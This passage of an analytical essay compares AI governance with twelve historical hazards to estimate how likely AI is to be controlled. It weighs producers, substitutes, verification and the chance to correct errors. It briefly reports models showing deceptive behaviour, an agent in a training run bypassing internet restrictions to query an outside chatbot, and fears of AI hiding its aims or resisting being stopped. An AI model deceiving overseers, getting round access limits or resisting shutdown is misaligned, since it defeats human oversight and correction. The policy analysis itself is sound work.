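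Giving each feature its own factor and multiplying them would exaggerate the combined effect, because the features overlap. Three unfavourable features that each halved the odds would reduce 30% to 5% if they were independent. But strong military incentives, for example, also make compliance hard to check, because governments hide military projects.

### The nuclear analogy

Scholars have compared AI with nuclear technology more thoroughly than with any of the other eleven cases. Hatz sorted the 43 works in the review into four groups, which covered the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The same differences come up repeatedly in these works. AI is software, it develops faster, private companies lead it, and governments don't share a view of its dangers as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

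Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is still useful, because many of its uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. Scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence from it and learn what to avoid. For example, the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, seeing it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. A proposal that locked in one country's lead in AI could fail for the same reason. Scholars also learn from the history that governments once seriously discussed handing a dangerous technology to an international body.

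The review covers only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. People who think the comparison is worthless had little reason to write such works, so the sample favours those who find it useful. Hatz's conclusion also doesn't help much in estimating a base rate. A warning about what to avoid can be useful even if AI is very different from nuclear weapons, but a success rate carries over only if the cases are alike in the ways that affect success.

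### AI compared with the twelve cases

| Feature | Closest of the twelve cases | Direction for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | Ozone depletion, with a couple of dozen companies | Favourable for now |
| Substitutes | Climate change, where a substitute must do most of the same work | Probably unfavourable |
| Visible damage | Laboratory escapes, where often only the staff know | Mixed |
| Chance to correct errors | Airliner accidents for optimists, nuclear war for pessimists | Disputed |
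| Commercial and military incentives | Nuclear proliferation, with large profits added | Unfavourable |
| Checkable compliance | Nuclear proliferation, but with less to inspect | Unfavourable |

**Number of producers.** Only a few companies build the most capable models, and the advanced chips they need come from a concentrated supply chain. Some of the scholars Hatz reviewed want governments to control those chips much as they control uranium. But once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable computers can copy and run the model.

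The twelve cases give a rough idea of how much having few main producers or parties should raise the base rate. Excluding the two disputed dangers, seven of the ten cases had few: ozone, leaded petrol, asbestos, tobacco, airliners and the two nuclear cases. Laboratory escapes, climate change and antimicrobial resistance had many. If late control counts as success, all seven were managed and the other three were not. Under Freitas-Groff's half-case rule, having few producers is then about 7.5 times as common among successes as among failures, which would raise the base rate from 68% to 94%. If late control counts as failure, the ratio is only about 1.6, and the rate rises from 32% to 42%. Having few producers therefore seems to help people control a danger eventually, but is much less help in stopping it before the main harm. The sorting is rough and could be biased, since anyone who does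 it already knows how the cases turned out.

The obvious substitute for a general AI agent is a set of narrow systems that each do one job. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nuclear reactors, where narrow automated tools handle the tasks that need superhuman speed and people control the rest. If narrow systems could do most of what customers want, restricting general ones would cost companies little. But companies are trying to sell general ability itself, and there is no sign yet of a substitute comparable to those that replaced CFCs.

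**Visible damage.** Hugging Face disclosed the July attack within days, but the public learned of the Medicare breach only after three months. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deceptive behaviour. They regard it as an engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internals, whereas people who fear a superintelligence expect it to hide its aims until it is too late. Even without deception, damage could be hard to trace. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI with the slow, uncertain effects of a nuclear winter rather than the immediate effects of nuclear war. If so, AI's harms would build up gradually, as those of leaded petrol did.

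**Chance to correct errors.** OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past the company's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Optimists can point out that people noticed both errors and responded, but pessimists can reply that the first response did not prevent the second error and that neither system was capable enough to resist being stopped.

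**Commercial and military incentives.** Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety can be good for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one industry, in which a crash is easy to blame on the company. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves out one of the strongest incentives to take risks.

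OpenAI's pauses show that a company will give up some progress for safety, at least after an embarrassing incident. By contrast, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate in February 2026. Governments have mixed motives too. Donald Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In one model that Hatz reviewed, close competition is especially dangerous, and spending on safety can even increase the risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner.

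Compliance with nuclear agreements and bans on certain gases can be checked, because inspectors can measure uranium and scientists can detect the gases in the air. An AI model is a file that someone can copy without leaving any trace outside the building. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* treats the difference between physical and non-physical assets as a central difficulty for governing AI. Hatz reports a more hopeful analysis, which found verification might be no harder than for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrated on chips. However, chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive.

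The agreements of 2026 depend little on verification. In September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed the same month to hold talks on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments expected to share methods of testing models before release and had agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Both steps could prevent misunderstandings, but neither requires a government to admit foreign inspectors.

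### How much depends on a second try

One of the six features is favourable, and most of the others are unfavourable or disputed, so "half as favourable" is a reasonable summary. A pessimist would object that the chance to correct errors matters more than the other five combined, and the twelve cases partly support this. The base rate is 68% if people can recover from a failure with AI, because late control then counts as success, and 32% if they can't.

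Let *q* be the chance that the first serious failure allows no second try. The starting rate, before any adjustment for the other features, is then:

starting rate = 32% × *q* + 68% × (1 − *q*)

The starting estimate is about 61% for someone who puts *q* at 20% and about 39% for someone who puts it at 80%. The twelve cases provide almost no evidence about *q*. Companies fought the regulation of lead and tobacco, and bacteria evolve to survive antibiotics, but none of the hazards could plan to stop people from correcting their mistakes.
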